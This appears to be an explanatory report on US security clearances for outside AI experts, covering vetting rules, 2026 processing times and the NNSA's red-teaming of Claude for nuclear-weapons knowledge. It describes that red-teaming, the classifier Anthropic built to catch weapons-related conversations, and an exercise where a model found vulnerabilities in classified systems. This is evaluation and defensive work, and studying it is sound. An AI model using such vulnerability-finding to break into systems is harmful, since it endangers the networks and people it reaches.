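# Security clearances and trusted standing in national-security agencies for AI experts

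## Security clearances and trusted standing explained

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. Classified information is information the government keeps secret because it judges that its release would damage national security. The United States is the main example here because its clearance system is very large and publicly documented. About 4.2 million people held an American clearance in October 2019, roughly 1.4 million of them at the top level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). A Pentagon official gave senators a similar total in 2023.

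Clearances matter for AI because some judgements about advanced AI systems depend on secrets. Someone checking whether a model gives correct help with a nuclear weapon has to know what correct help looks like, and the government doesn't publish that. Many people who study the dangers of advanced AI work outside government and the AI companies, at nonprofits, at universities or on their own. If a government decided in a hurry that it needed these researchers, it would have to give them formal permission to see secrets. Separately, it would have to start consulting, briefing and believing them, which amounts to trusted standing and has no formal process.

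### What each level opens

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". They must be able to describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control, and it must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources, cryptology, the vulnerabilities of important systems and weapons of mass destruction. A company's private test of its own AI model therefore does not become classified under this order merely because the result is frightening, though the same test could be classified if the company ran it for an agency.

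Agencies keep sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which concerns intelligence sources and methods, in separate compartments with further limits on access. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues that the research organisation RAND prepared for the US government, describes SCI as a designation that lets a Top Secret holder into particular compartments. It is not a fourth level above Top Secret, though people often take it for one. A person with "Top Secret/SCI" therefore has Top Secret eligibility plus approval for SCI, but may still lack access to most compartments. Special access programmes work in a similar way for highly sensitive projects.

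The Energy Department, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, has its own names for clearances. Judging by the headings of the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of federal agencies, its Q clearance roughly matches Top Secret and its L clearance matches Confidential and Secret. The legal basis also differs, because the department's rules in that code cover classified matter and special nuclear material under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a statute separate from the executive order. In 2017, however, the department adopted the same guidelines for judging character that other agencies use.

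None of these clearances is enough by itself to give someone access to classified information. Under *Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 executive order, an agency may show an employee classified information only if the employee is eligible, has a demonstrated need to know that information and has signed a nondisclosure agreement. A Top Secret holder who works on submarines has no need to know about a foreign AI programme, so the officials who hold that file should refuse to show it.

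Many people who are eligible for access to classified information don't have it. Aftergood (2021), in *Transforming Security Clearance Policy*, reported from the government's tally that only about two-thirds of cleared people in 2019 had received access, which left well over a million who were eligible but had none. According to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, agencies deliberately vet some people in advance and withhold access until the work requires it, because limiting the number of readers reduces risk.

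### From sponsor to access

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own, however expert they are. A sponsor, either a federal agency or a cleared contractor going through one, must decide that the work requires access to classified information and nominate the person. The government will not request or pay for an investigation until it has offered the person a position that requires such access. The person must normally be a US citizen. An agency with a compelling reason can give limited access to a foreign citizen with special expertise, but only if investigators can properly examine the previous ten years of that person's life.

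The applicant next fills in a long questionnaire about their life and usually gives fingerprints. The agency runs initial checks on credit, identity, citizenship and criminal records. An investigator then compares the answers with the records, interviews the applicant if the level requires it, and talks to references and other contacts. Most investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out more than 95 per cent of federal background investigations. In 2023 it charged other agencies $420 for the lighter of the two usual kinds of investigation and $5,410 for the fuller one. Investigators collect facts but don't decide whether to grant the clearance. Applicants sometimes leave out an awkward episode to improve their chances, which is a mistake. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) warns that failing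 to disclose drug use can raise more serious concerns than the use itself.

Adjudication, the decision itself, falls to a trained federal employee, generally at the sponsoring agency. The standard is Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which contains the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017); the Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence under another title. It has thirteen guidelines:

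- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence (ties abroad that could divide someone's loyalty or expose them to pressure)
- foreign preference (acting as though another country came first)
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct, including honesty during the vetting itself
- money, above all unresolved debts
- drinking
- illegal drugs and the misuse of legal ones
- psychological conditions that could affect judgement or reliability
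- crime
- the person's record of looking after protected information
- outside activities (work or commitments that could conflict with security duties)
- conduct on computer systems

Adjudicators weigh what they call the whole person, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, why they did it and whether they have changed. Debt, dual citizenship, past drug use or an old arrest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Current use of illegal drugs generally does, including marijuana use in states that allow it.

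The rule for close cases is much less forgiving. Adjudicators may find someone eligible only when doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A problem under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal, even if nobody has shown that the applicant is dangerous. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination, and one agency may reject a risk that another would accept.

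If the decision is favorable, the sponsor grants the clearance. The person then signs a nondisclosure agreement, attends a security briefing and gets access to what the work requires. Vetting continues for as long as the person stays in the job. Agencies used to reopen each case every five to ten years. Under continuous vetting, an automated system now checks cleared people against databases on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and public records, and any information their own agency adds. In May 2026, DCSA ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors, who now submit an updated questionnaire every five years instead (DCSA, 2026).

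Walsh and colleagues write that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now in the system, but that may be slightly premature. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, puts enrolment at 74 per cent of the vetted federal workforce in the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. It also reports about 1.1 alerts worth acting on per quarter for every hundred people enrolled.

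### Interim clearances, facilities and transfers

An interim clearance is temporary eligibility that an agency can grant on the basis of early checks, before the full investigation is finished. According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, the agency routinely considers every applicant submitted by a cleared contractor, decides when the investigation opens, and generally leaves the interim clearance in force until the investigation closes. The sponsor can withdraw it at any time. An interim Secret clearance does not give access to communications-security material, NATO material or restricted nuclear data, according to *What You Should Know About Interim Security Clearances*, an article on Military.com. An AI expert needed for work on cryptography or nuclear weapons might therefore be unable to see the relevant files.

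Stronger exceptions exist for people whom a senior official badly wants. According to the Congressional Research Service, the head of an intelligence agency can allow temporary access to SCI before an investigation is complete, and any agency head can give emergency access to an otherwise ineligible person to respond to an imminent threat. These exceptions let a determined agency head move fast, but they don't help an expert whom no agency head has heard of.

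Both people and organisations need approval. A facility clearance is a finding that a company, university or nonprofit may have its staff do classified work. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the conditions. An organisation cannot apply for itself, so a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. It must need access to classified information for a legitimate government purpose. It must also be a US entity located on US territory and free of serious foreign control. Its senior manager, security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must all hold clearances. An agency can request a limited facility clearance for one narrowly defined contract if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

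All this suits a defence manufacturer better than a small, grant-funded research group. Universities also complain about the fit. At a March 2026 meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security, one speaker urged DCSA not to force them into a copy of the company process (Information Security Oversight Office, 2026). However, an agency can take on an individual researcher directly, without involving the researcher's employer, because the common guidelines cover consultants, experts and grantees as well as employees.

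An organization with a facility clearance needs separate government approval to keep classified material on its premises. The rules are strictest for SCI, which people read and discuss in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room that officials have accredited against eavesdropping. They leave their phones and laptops outside. A researcher whose employer has no SCIF must travel to someone else's and cannot take the notes home.

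A 2004 law requires each agency to accept the others' investigations and clearance decisions, a principle known as reciprocity. DCSA has handled clearance transfers between agencies in about a day on average since 2022. Most exceptions involve Top Secret, SCI and special access work, where the receiving agency can require a polygraph or re-examine an old file. The Congressional Research Service found it difficult to determine how often agencies accept each other's clearances in practice.

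### Duties that outlast the job

People who hold a clearance must keep the government informed about themselves. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2020), contractors' cleared employees must report foreign travel and foreign contacts, among other things. This duty ends when they stop doing cleared work.

The nondisclosure agreement has no end date, so its obligations continue after the person changes jobs and after the clearance lapses. The government can bring civil or administrative action against someone who breaks them, separately from any criminal charge. People who are given access to SCI sign a further agreement that commits them to prepublication review. Before they show uncleared readers any writing that touches on what they learned, including fiction, they must submit it to the government, which checks it for classified material.

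Prepublication review is probably the most serious drawback of a clearance for someone who lives by publishing, and it is easy to underrate when signing. The author no longer makes the final decision about whether a paragraph is safe to publish. Executive Order 13526 also allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new, and a survey article is more or less a compilation by definition. The order encourages cleared people to challenge classifications they think are improper, but it excludes documents under prepublication review from the challenge procedure.

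### The four parts of trusted standing

A person can have either a clearance or trusted standing without the other. The President, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices need no clearance because their offices entitle them to classified information, although members of Congress must still have a need to know. About a million people in Aftergood's figures are eligible for access to classified information but don't have it. An outside expert's standing has four parts: eligibility, a sponsor with a use for the expert, a record of being consulted, and political acceptance.

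The vetting process determines only eligibility. The process is slow and intrusive, but the criteria are public, and a patient applicant with an uncomplicated background can expect to meet them.

Finding a sponsor who has work for the expert is harder than finding one willing to sign the papers. Someone inside must have a question the expert can answer, a budget to pay for the answer, and enough authority over the relevant files to establish a need to know. Otherwise, the clearance goes unused. It becomes inactive when the holder leaves for work that doesn't require access to classified information.

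A record of being consulted takes time to build. Officials often cannot check a technical warning themselves, so they rely on what they know of the person giving it: whether she has been right before, whether she kept quiet about the last thing she saw, and whether she understands what the agency can and can't do with her advice. An expert establishes these things over several rounds of smaller questions, and an agency in a crisis tends to call people who have already done so.

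Political acceptance means that those in charge, up to the White House, are willing to have the person in meetings and to let others know it. The law gives an expert little protection here. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) quotes Supreme Court language that the President's authority over such information comes mainly from the Constitution, apart from any grant by Congress. Some read this as total authority, though Congress has also legislated on clearances. Directive 4 states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. People who lose a clearance can appeal within the agency, but courts generally do not review the decision. Officials who no longer want an expert involved can also stop inviting her without revoking her clearance.

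Eligibility alone can be worth little, as an invented case shows. An engineer with a Top Secret/SCI clearance spends six years on radar software at a defence contractor, then leaves for a small nonprofit that studies AI risk. Her clearance goes inactive, but she would have to start again as a first-time applicant only after more than 24 months, under the rule in *Processing an Applicant for an Industrial Personnel Security Clearance*, an archived DCSA page. Eleven months in, she suspects that a new AI model can find weaknesses in a cipher the military uses. The government still regards her as trustworthy on paper, but her nonprofit has no classified contract or facility clearance, and no agency has a job for her, so she cannot read the assessment that would confirm or refute her suspicion. Nobody at the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence and code-making agency, has ever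 consulted her, and her new director spent the spring attacking the administration's AI policy on television. She writes to the agency's public email address to report her suspicion.

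## How long a clearance takes in 2026

A Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took an average of 243 days, or about eight months, and a Secret clearance took 197 days, according to figures DCSA presented in September 2026. ClearanceJobs, a job board for cleared workers, reported both averages from a public meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security, which the Information Security Oversight Office had scheduled for 2 September (ISOO, 2026). These appear to be the newest contractor averages as of early December.

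A hypothetical 34-year-old machine-learning engineer has a mortgage, a few holidays abroad and little else to investigate. A cleared contractor hires her for a Pentagon project and begins her Top Secret application on 7 April 2026. If each phase takes the average time, initiation, the paperwork before investigators receive the case, lasts 20 days and ends on 27 April. The investigation then takes 97 days, until 2 August, and adjudication takes 126, so she gets her decision on 6 December. A colleague who applied for a Secret clearance on the same day would spend 21, 59 and 117 days in the three phases and get a decision on 21 October. During the engineer's wait, the President issued Executive Order 14409, the order behind the NSA's classified tests of AI models.

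More than half of her wait comes after the investigators have finished. DCSA had completed many open investigations over the previous winter, and the files reached adjudicators faster than they could decide them. Slides attached to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that contractor cases under investigation fell from about 24,000 at the end of September 2025 to 13,500 on 21 February 2026, while cases in adjudication doubled from about 6,000 to 12,000. A DCSA adviser told the March meeting that she expected adjudication to speed up noticeably by the next quarter. The September averages show little sign of this, although the comparison is rough because DCSA changed how it calculates them.

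The wait rarely means anyone doubts the applicant. The director of the Pentagon's hearings and appeals office told the same meeting that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

### Why the official figures disagree

Official figures for how long a Top Secret case takes range from 60 to 243 days, all published for roughly the same part of 2026. They differ mostly because they measure different things.

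One difference is whether the average includes slow cases. Under an approach that Congress established in 2004, agencies reported the average for only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, published by the officials in charge of vetting reform, switched to counting every case in its figures for April to June 2026. DCSA made the same change to its contractor figures. The council reported that DCSA's Top Secret-level investigations that quarter averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent of cases and 82 days for all cases. Those averages imply that the slowest tenth averaged around 220 days for the investigation alone. That figure is probably more relevant than either reported average to an applicant with relatives abroad or an old bankruptcy.

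The averages also differ in whose cases they include. In October to December 2025, contractors waited longer than the government's workforce as a whole. ClearanceJobs gave 227 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance and 156 for Secret, while the Performance Accountability Council gave 205 and 92 for the whole government. Both sets of figures cover the full process for the fastest 90 per cent of cases. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator writing for ClearanceJobs, attributes the difference to the very large number of military recruits in the government-wide data. Many recruits are barely out of school and have little history to check, which may be why the gap is so much wider at the Secret level. Henderson expects civilian employees at the Pentagon to wait about as long as contractors. The contractor average is therefore the better guide for an outside AI expert, whether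 a company or an agency does the hiring.

Figures for clearance times differ most depending on whether they cover only the investigation or the whole process. An announcement that Top Secret investigations now take 67 days may be accurate, but getting the clearance takes months longer.

| Whose cases | Period | Cases counted | What the figure covers | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
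| Contractors | Presented September 2026 | All | Whole process | 243 | 197 | ClearanceJobs |
| Contractors | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | Whole process | 227 | 156 | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | Whole process | 205 | 92 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole government | April–June 2026, projected | Fastest 90% | Whole process | 146 | 82 | Performance Accountability Council |
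| All DCSA customers | April–June 2026 | All | Investigation only | 82 | 57 | Performance Accountability Council |
| All DCSA customers | April–June 2026 | Fastest 90% | Investigation only | 67 | 49 | Performance Accountability Council |

The council's investigation figures cover "high risk" cases, which include Top Secret clearances, and "moderate risk" cases, which include Secret clearances. These categories also include some sensitive jobs that need no clearance.

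Even after allowing for all this, some official numbers don't match. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for April to June 2026 gives investigation times of 60 and 40 days, while the main report it accompanies gives 67 and 49. In its report for January to March, the council announced Top Secret investigations of 57 days "by the end of the quarter", but its next report gave 90 days for the same quarter. The lower figure may cover the final weeks and the higher one the full three months, but the council doesn't explain the difference.

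It is also not entirely clear when the count begins. The council's supplement counts from the moment an agency begins collecting information from the applicant. At the March meeting, officials confirmed that for the contractor figures, initiation begins only after the applicant's form has gone through the system. Officials at several agencies said that filling in the form takes 3 to 10 days and correcting a rejected one takes another 2 to 5. If the September averages leave this time out, and the engineer needed the full 15 days, her decision would slip from 6 December to 21 December. None of the definitions includes the time an expert spends looking for a sponsor.

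### Errors in the older data

Many of the timing figures for 2020 to 2024 were wrong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recalculated seven agencies' clearance data for April to June 2024 from the agencies' own case records. GAO reported in *Personnel Security Clearances* (December 2025) that 36 of the 42 timing statistics it checked were inaccurate, by 1 to 63 per cent.

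One mistake at DCSA caused 30 of those 36 errors. The rule was to remove the tenth of cases that were slowest overall and calculate every average from the rest. DCSA instead removed the slowest tenth again for each phase, so the averages for initiation, investigation and adjudication each described a different set of people.

This made the process look faster. Suppose, for example, that nine of ten applicants spend 20 days in initiation and the tenth spends 100 because she keeps getting her form wrong. Her investigation then goes quickly, so someone else has the longest case overall. The proper method excludes that person and keeps her, so initiation averages 29 days. DCSA's method excludes her from the initiation average because she was slowest in that phase, so the average falls to 20. It does the same in each later phase with whoever was slowest there.

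The real effects were of a similar size. For the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, the mistake produced an average initiation time of 28 days instead of 36. It also made the Pentagon appear to have met a timeliness goal for contractors that it had missed. Because DCSA handles so much of the government's vetting, the mistake affected the timing data for 95 per cent of completed clearances. The wrong figures went to Congress and into the council's public reports.

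DCSA agreed with the finding and said it had corrected its method for data from October 2024 onwards. Counting every case, rather than removing the slowest tenth, should prevent this mistake from recurring. GAO's check was limited because the seven agencies were not a representative sample and recalculating averages from case records cannot reveal wrong dates in those records. GAO recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which collects the data, set up a proper process for testing the data's reliability. The office neither explicitly accepted nor rejected the recommendation. In July 2026, personnel vetting was still among the areas that GAO (2026) wanted the office to address urgently.

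### From the old peak to the 2026 backlog

Clearances used to take much longer than they do now. Top Secret investigations once averaged 411 days and Secret investigations 173, before falling to 79 and 56 in 2020, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA Reports Improvements in Security Clearance Processing*. Overall processing time for Top Secret also fell, from 305 days in 2019 to 135 in the third quarter of 2020, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting. DCSA began using its faulty method in the 2020 fiscal year, so the improvement may have been somewhat smaller than it looked, but a fall from 411 days to 79 is too large for that error alone to explain.

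The improvement didn't last. GAO found that average times for first-time Top Secret clearances kept rising from fiscal year 2022 to 2025, and that agencies missed their goals in nearly every phase. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does it Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025) described contractor times as fairly flat over the year to spring 2025, with Top Secret cases taking roughly 240 to 250 days. Government-wide, the full Top Secret process reached 220 days in July to September 2025.

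Investigations then sped up quickly. DCSA's open cases fell from about 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to about 98,000 in January 2026. The fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret investigations took an average of 157 days in July to September 2025, 108 in the next quarter, then 90, then 67. The council called the speeds it reported for early 2026 the best in more than a decade. The full process also became faster, but less so for contractors, because so many of their files were by then waiting for adjudicators.

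Members of Congress were not convinced that DCSA could keep this up. At a hearing that ClearanceJobs (2026) covered in February, several pressed for a permanent director, and DCSA got one in May. The council, however, forecast that the backlog would shrink over the summer to below 100,000 by the end of September.

The backlog grew to more than 152,000 cases in April to June. The council's supplement gives two causes. Automated checks on people who already hold clearances produced many more alerts for investigators to follow up, and these cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 within the quarter. The military and other agencies also sent in many more requests, some for critical missions and others for seasonal hiring or jobs that now needed a higher level of vetting. The main report gives a backlog of 121,000 for the same quarter. If that figure excludes the alert cases, that would explain most of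 the difference, since 152,000 minus 27,000 is 125,000.

Investigations continued to speed up while the backlog grew, but the average times count only completed cases, so a case that joins the queue in June may not affect them for months. The council also warned of slower investigations in the coming quarters. People who apply in the winter of 2026 may therefore wait longer than the September averages suggest.

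Clearances take much longer than the council's targets, which are 75 days for the full process in Top Secret-level cases and 40 in Secret-level ones. On that schedule, the engineer would have had her answer on 21 June. For investigations alone, the main report sets goals of 45 and 15 days across all cases, while the supplement has 60 and 20.

DCSA hopes to speed up clearances with AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI to make many tiny decisions and then bring the results to a human. That could make investigations much shorter, but it would have less effect on the total time. If the engineer's investigation had taken no time, she would still have spent 146 days in initiation and adjudication. Automated adjudication exists for simple cases, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies used it by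 June 2026. However, the rules the council describes cover Secret-level cases and certain positions of public trust, so a person would presumably still have to decide the engineer's case.

Clearance delays hold up hiring at agencies that are short of technical staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks from attack, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September, according to its head (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was trying to rebuild after losing staff the year before.

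### What lengthens the wait, and what shortens it

After 243 days, the engineer has only Top Secret eligibility. If her project uses intelligence material, she also needs approval for SCI, which involves a separate nomination and a formal briefing into each compartment. Contractors complained at the March 2026 meeting that the military services had done nothing for more than a year to fix delays in this step. The Air Force was an exception, and a Pentagon official said its pilot scheme had cut processing times by 60 to 80 per cent and recovered about $100 million a year in work that contractors could not otherwise have billed. Savings on that scale suggest that many cleared people had been idle.

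Getting a job inside an intelligence agency usually takes longer. The intelligence agencies' careers website gives an average of 9 to 12 months for the entire process, including any polygraph. If the engineer had started that process on 7 April, she could have expected an answer between January and April 2027. Polygraphs have their own backlog, which ClearanceJobs lists among the reasons many Top Secret candidates wait closer to a year.

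The intelligence agencies warn applicants that already holding a clearance may not speed up their process. Transfers within the Pentagon are usually quick, but an unresolved alert from the automated checks can stop a contractor's employee from moving to a new contract or special access programme. Industry representatives complained in September that they had no reliable estimate of how long DCSA takes to resolve these alerts.

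An employer new to classified work faces delays that average clearance times for individuals don't include. If the senior staff who must be cleared are also first-time applicants, the employer's facility clearance may take about as long as the engineer's own. In March DCSA was still drafting a handbook meant to reduce the number of sponsorship packages it returns to newcomers. Some work also requires an accredited SCIF, and contractors at the March meeting said accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, largely because of a backlog at a single accrediting body. A small AI nonprofit that started these processes in April 2026 could easily have a cleared researcher in December but no place for her to read classified material until summer 2027. Congress has authorised a pilot scheme that lets small contractors and universities use another provider's classified systems instead of building their own,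 which may eventually spare some of them the expense.

Most people start work before the wait is over. Agencies can make a preliminary determination, an early decision that someone is safe enough to start work, after checking the forms, the fingerprints and a few of the most informative records. From April to June 2026, this took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones, so the engineer could have started by 1 May.

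The council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers going through vetting start this way, so it argues that the full processing time overstates how long most of them wait. That argument is reasonable for the workforce as a whole, but the estimate is shaky. Only about half of agencies had supplied data in the preceding quarter, and the total includes low-risk jobs at the Agriculture Department that involve no secrets.

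A preliminary determination lets the engineer start work by writing unclassified code and attending training, but it does not give her access to classified files. To open one before December, she needs an interim clearance or an emergency exception from an agency head. On the average timetable, DCSA would decide on the interim clearance around the end of April. If she gets it, she could wait three weeks instead of eight months for access to the material it covers. Henderson has urged DCSA to publish how many contractor applicants receive interim clearances and how quickly, because applicants cannot otherwise tell how likely the shorter wait is.

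## Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge

An AI expert has good reason to wait eight months for a security clearance only if she needs secret information to judge the threat she studies. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of such a threat. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Anthropic's AI model, Claude, could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic lacked the secret information needed to check Claude's answers, but the government had it.

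### Restricted Data

Officials decide what to classify for most American secrets, but information about nuclear weapons falls under a stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

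Restricted Data is a category, not a level, so a weapons document is labeled with both a category and a level. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a new cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, and called it a Secret/Restricted Data environment.

The definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of where the data came from. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if its author has never seen a government document. In the best-known court case on this principle, the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together without access to classified documents. A judge blocked publication for some months. The government then dropped the case because similar material had appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the principle.

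No court appears to have decided whether text from a language model can be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. A company that wrote its own nuclear weapons exam on an office laptop, with a correct answer key, could in principle be creating Restricted Data.

### Why an uncleared tester cannot mark the answers

A tester without a clearance can compare a model's answers about weapon design with published physics, but where the public literature is vague or wrong, she has nothing to check them against. She might be alarmed by a fluent mistake or overlook a correct answer that sounds dull. If she grades only what she can verify, she learns how well the model repeats public information. That matters because a good summary could save a novice months of reading, but it doesn't tell her whether the model has worked out something the government keeps secret.

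She can't get around this by asking a friend at a weapons laboratory. The Energy Department's rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether publicly circulating weapons information is accurate, because doing so would reveal which of many guesses is correct.

The questions are also sensitive, because an expert asks about the things that matter and her list shows an outsider where to look. If twelve of twenty exam questions about a hypothetical machine with a hundred parts concern one dull-looking valve, anyone who reads the exam learns that the valve is important. The scores reveal even more. If the examiner scores ten versions of an answer that differ only in one number, and rates only one version dangerous, anyone who sees the scored answers learns the correct number.

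Questions typed into an ordinary chatbot go to the company's servers, so the NNSA needed a copy of the model inside a secure government system. Anthropic says that in April 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to have a model evaluated in a Top Secret environment. Some tests also require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. These are company secrets that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal, along with the test questions. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, calls for a government computing cluster with no connection to outside networks, partly for evaluations that use weapons-design data. The cluster need not be large, as the memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its models.

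### How the NNSA and Anthropic divided the work

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first revealed the testing publicly in November 2024. NNSA staff had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, questioning it as a hostile user might, and were due to continue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for such evaluations. Anthropic's policy lead said much the same about the government generally. Neither disclosed the results.

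Most public detail about the next stage comes from *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic's account of a tool it announced in August 2025. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA listed risk indicators, which distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic then used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations roughly as a spam filter sorts email.

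Testing the classifier raised a second confidentiality problem, because Anthropic didn't want to give its users' conversations to a national-security agency. Instead, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the system, and they repeated the cycle. Anthropic said that working together while each side kept its secrets was harder than the engineering.

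An uncleared engineer could apparently have done much of the building, because the government had already reduced its knowledge to a list she could use. But Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) says that the company runs no internal nuclear evaluations of the model itself and that the NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance", apparently without the detailed results. Anthropic doesn't publish those metrics.

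### What the classifier's scores mean

The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Because every error was a miss, those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, that means about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones. The classifier flagged none of the harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but one with a true false-positive rate of 3 per cent would also flag none of 80 nearly one time in eleven.

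Almost all real users are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, a classifier that caught 94.8 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, meaning fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct.

Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's actual traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know the company had switched it on. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well in use but gave no error rates for real traffic.

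These figures don't measure whether Claude knows anything dangerous, because the classifier sorts conversations only by topic. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she calls the company's promise security theatre. She argues that a model can draw only on its training data, so the classifier is pointless if that data contained no nuclear secrets.

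Khlaaf is right that a filter on a model with nothing to reveal protects very little. But a lack of nuclear secrets in Claude's training data wouldn't prove that it has nothing to reveal. The physicists of the 1940s also started without those secrets, and a model that reasons well might reconstruct some of what they worked out. The NNSA is one of the few bodies able to test whether Claude can do this. Because its results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier guards against a real danger or a theoretical one.

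### What has happened since

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. The company also sought more work with the Energy Department, and Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* lists the classifier among their past joint projects.

Anthropic then fell out with the administration over the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude. The company wanted assurances that Claude wouldn't be used for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and the Defense Secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. An NNSA spokesperson said in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump,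 Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

Neither side appears to have said publicly how that review ended or whether the nuclear testing continues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons. That could mean the partnership has lapsed or that the company reports on it elsewhere.

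Two years of cooperation in a Top Secret setting didn't protect Anthropic from a political dispute that had nothing to do with the quality of the nuclear work. An individual researcher with a much more limited record would probably have even less protection.

### Which AI threats need secrets to judge

Nuclear design is an extreme case, but classified knowledge matters for at least two other kinds of assessment. One is assessing rival countries' AI programmes. Analysts can learn a good deal from published papers, released models and chip purchases, but not what a foreign military has built in private. An estimate made without intercepted messages or human sources may be badly wrong.

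The other is attacks on secret computer networks. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives a milder account from an unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press. According to the official, Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during an exercise with intelligence agencies, but that didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Finding vulnerabilities is much less alarming than breaking in, and someone without access to the test results can't tell which happened.

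The NSA's classified cyber benchmarks address the same problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has drawn on secret expertise through an interagency taskforce. The Department of Energy lists the NSA and Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, among the taskforce's members.

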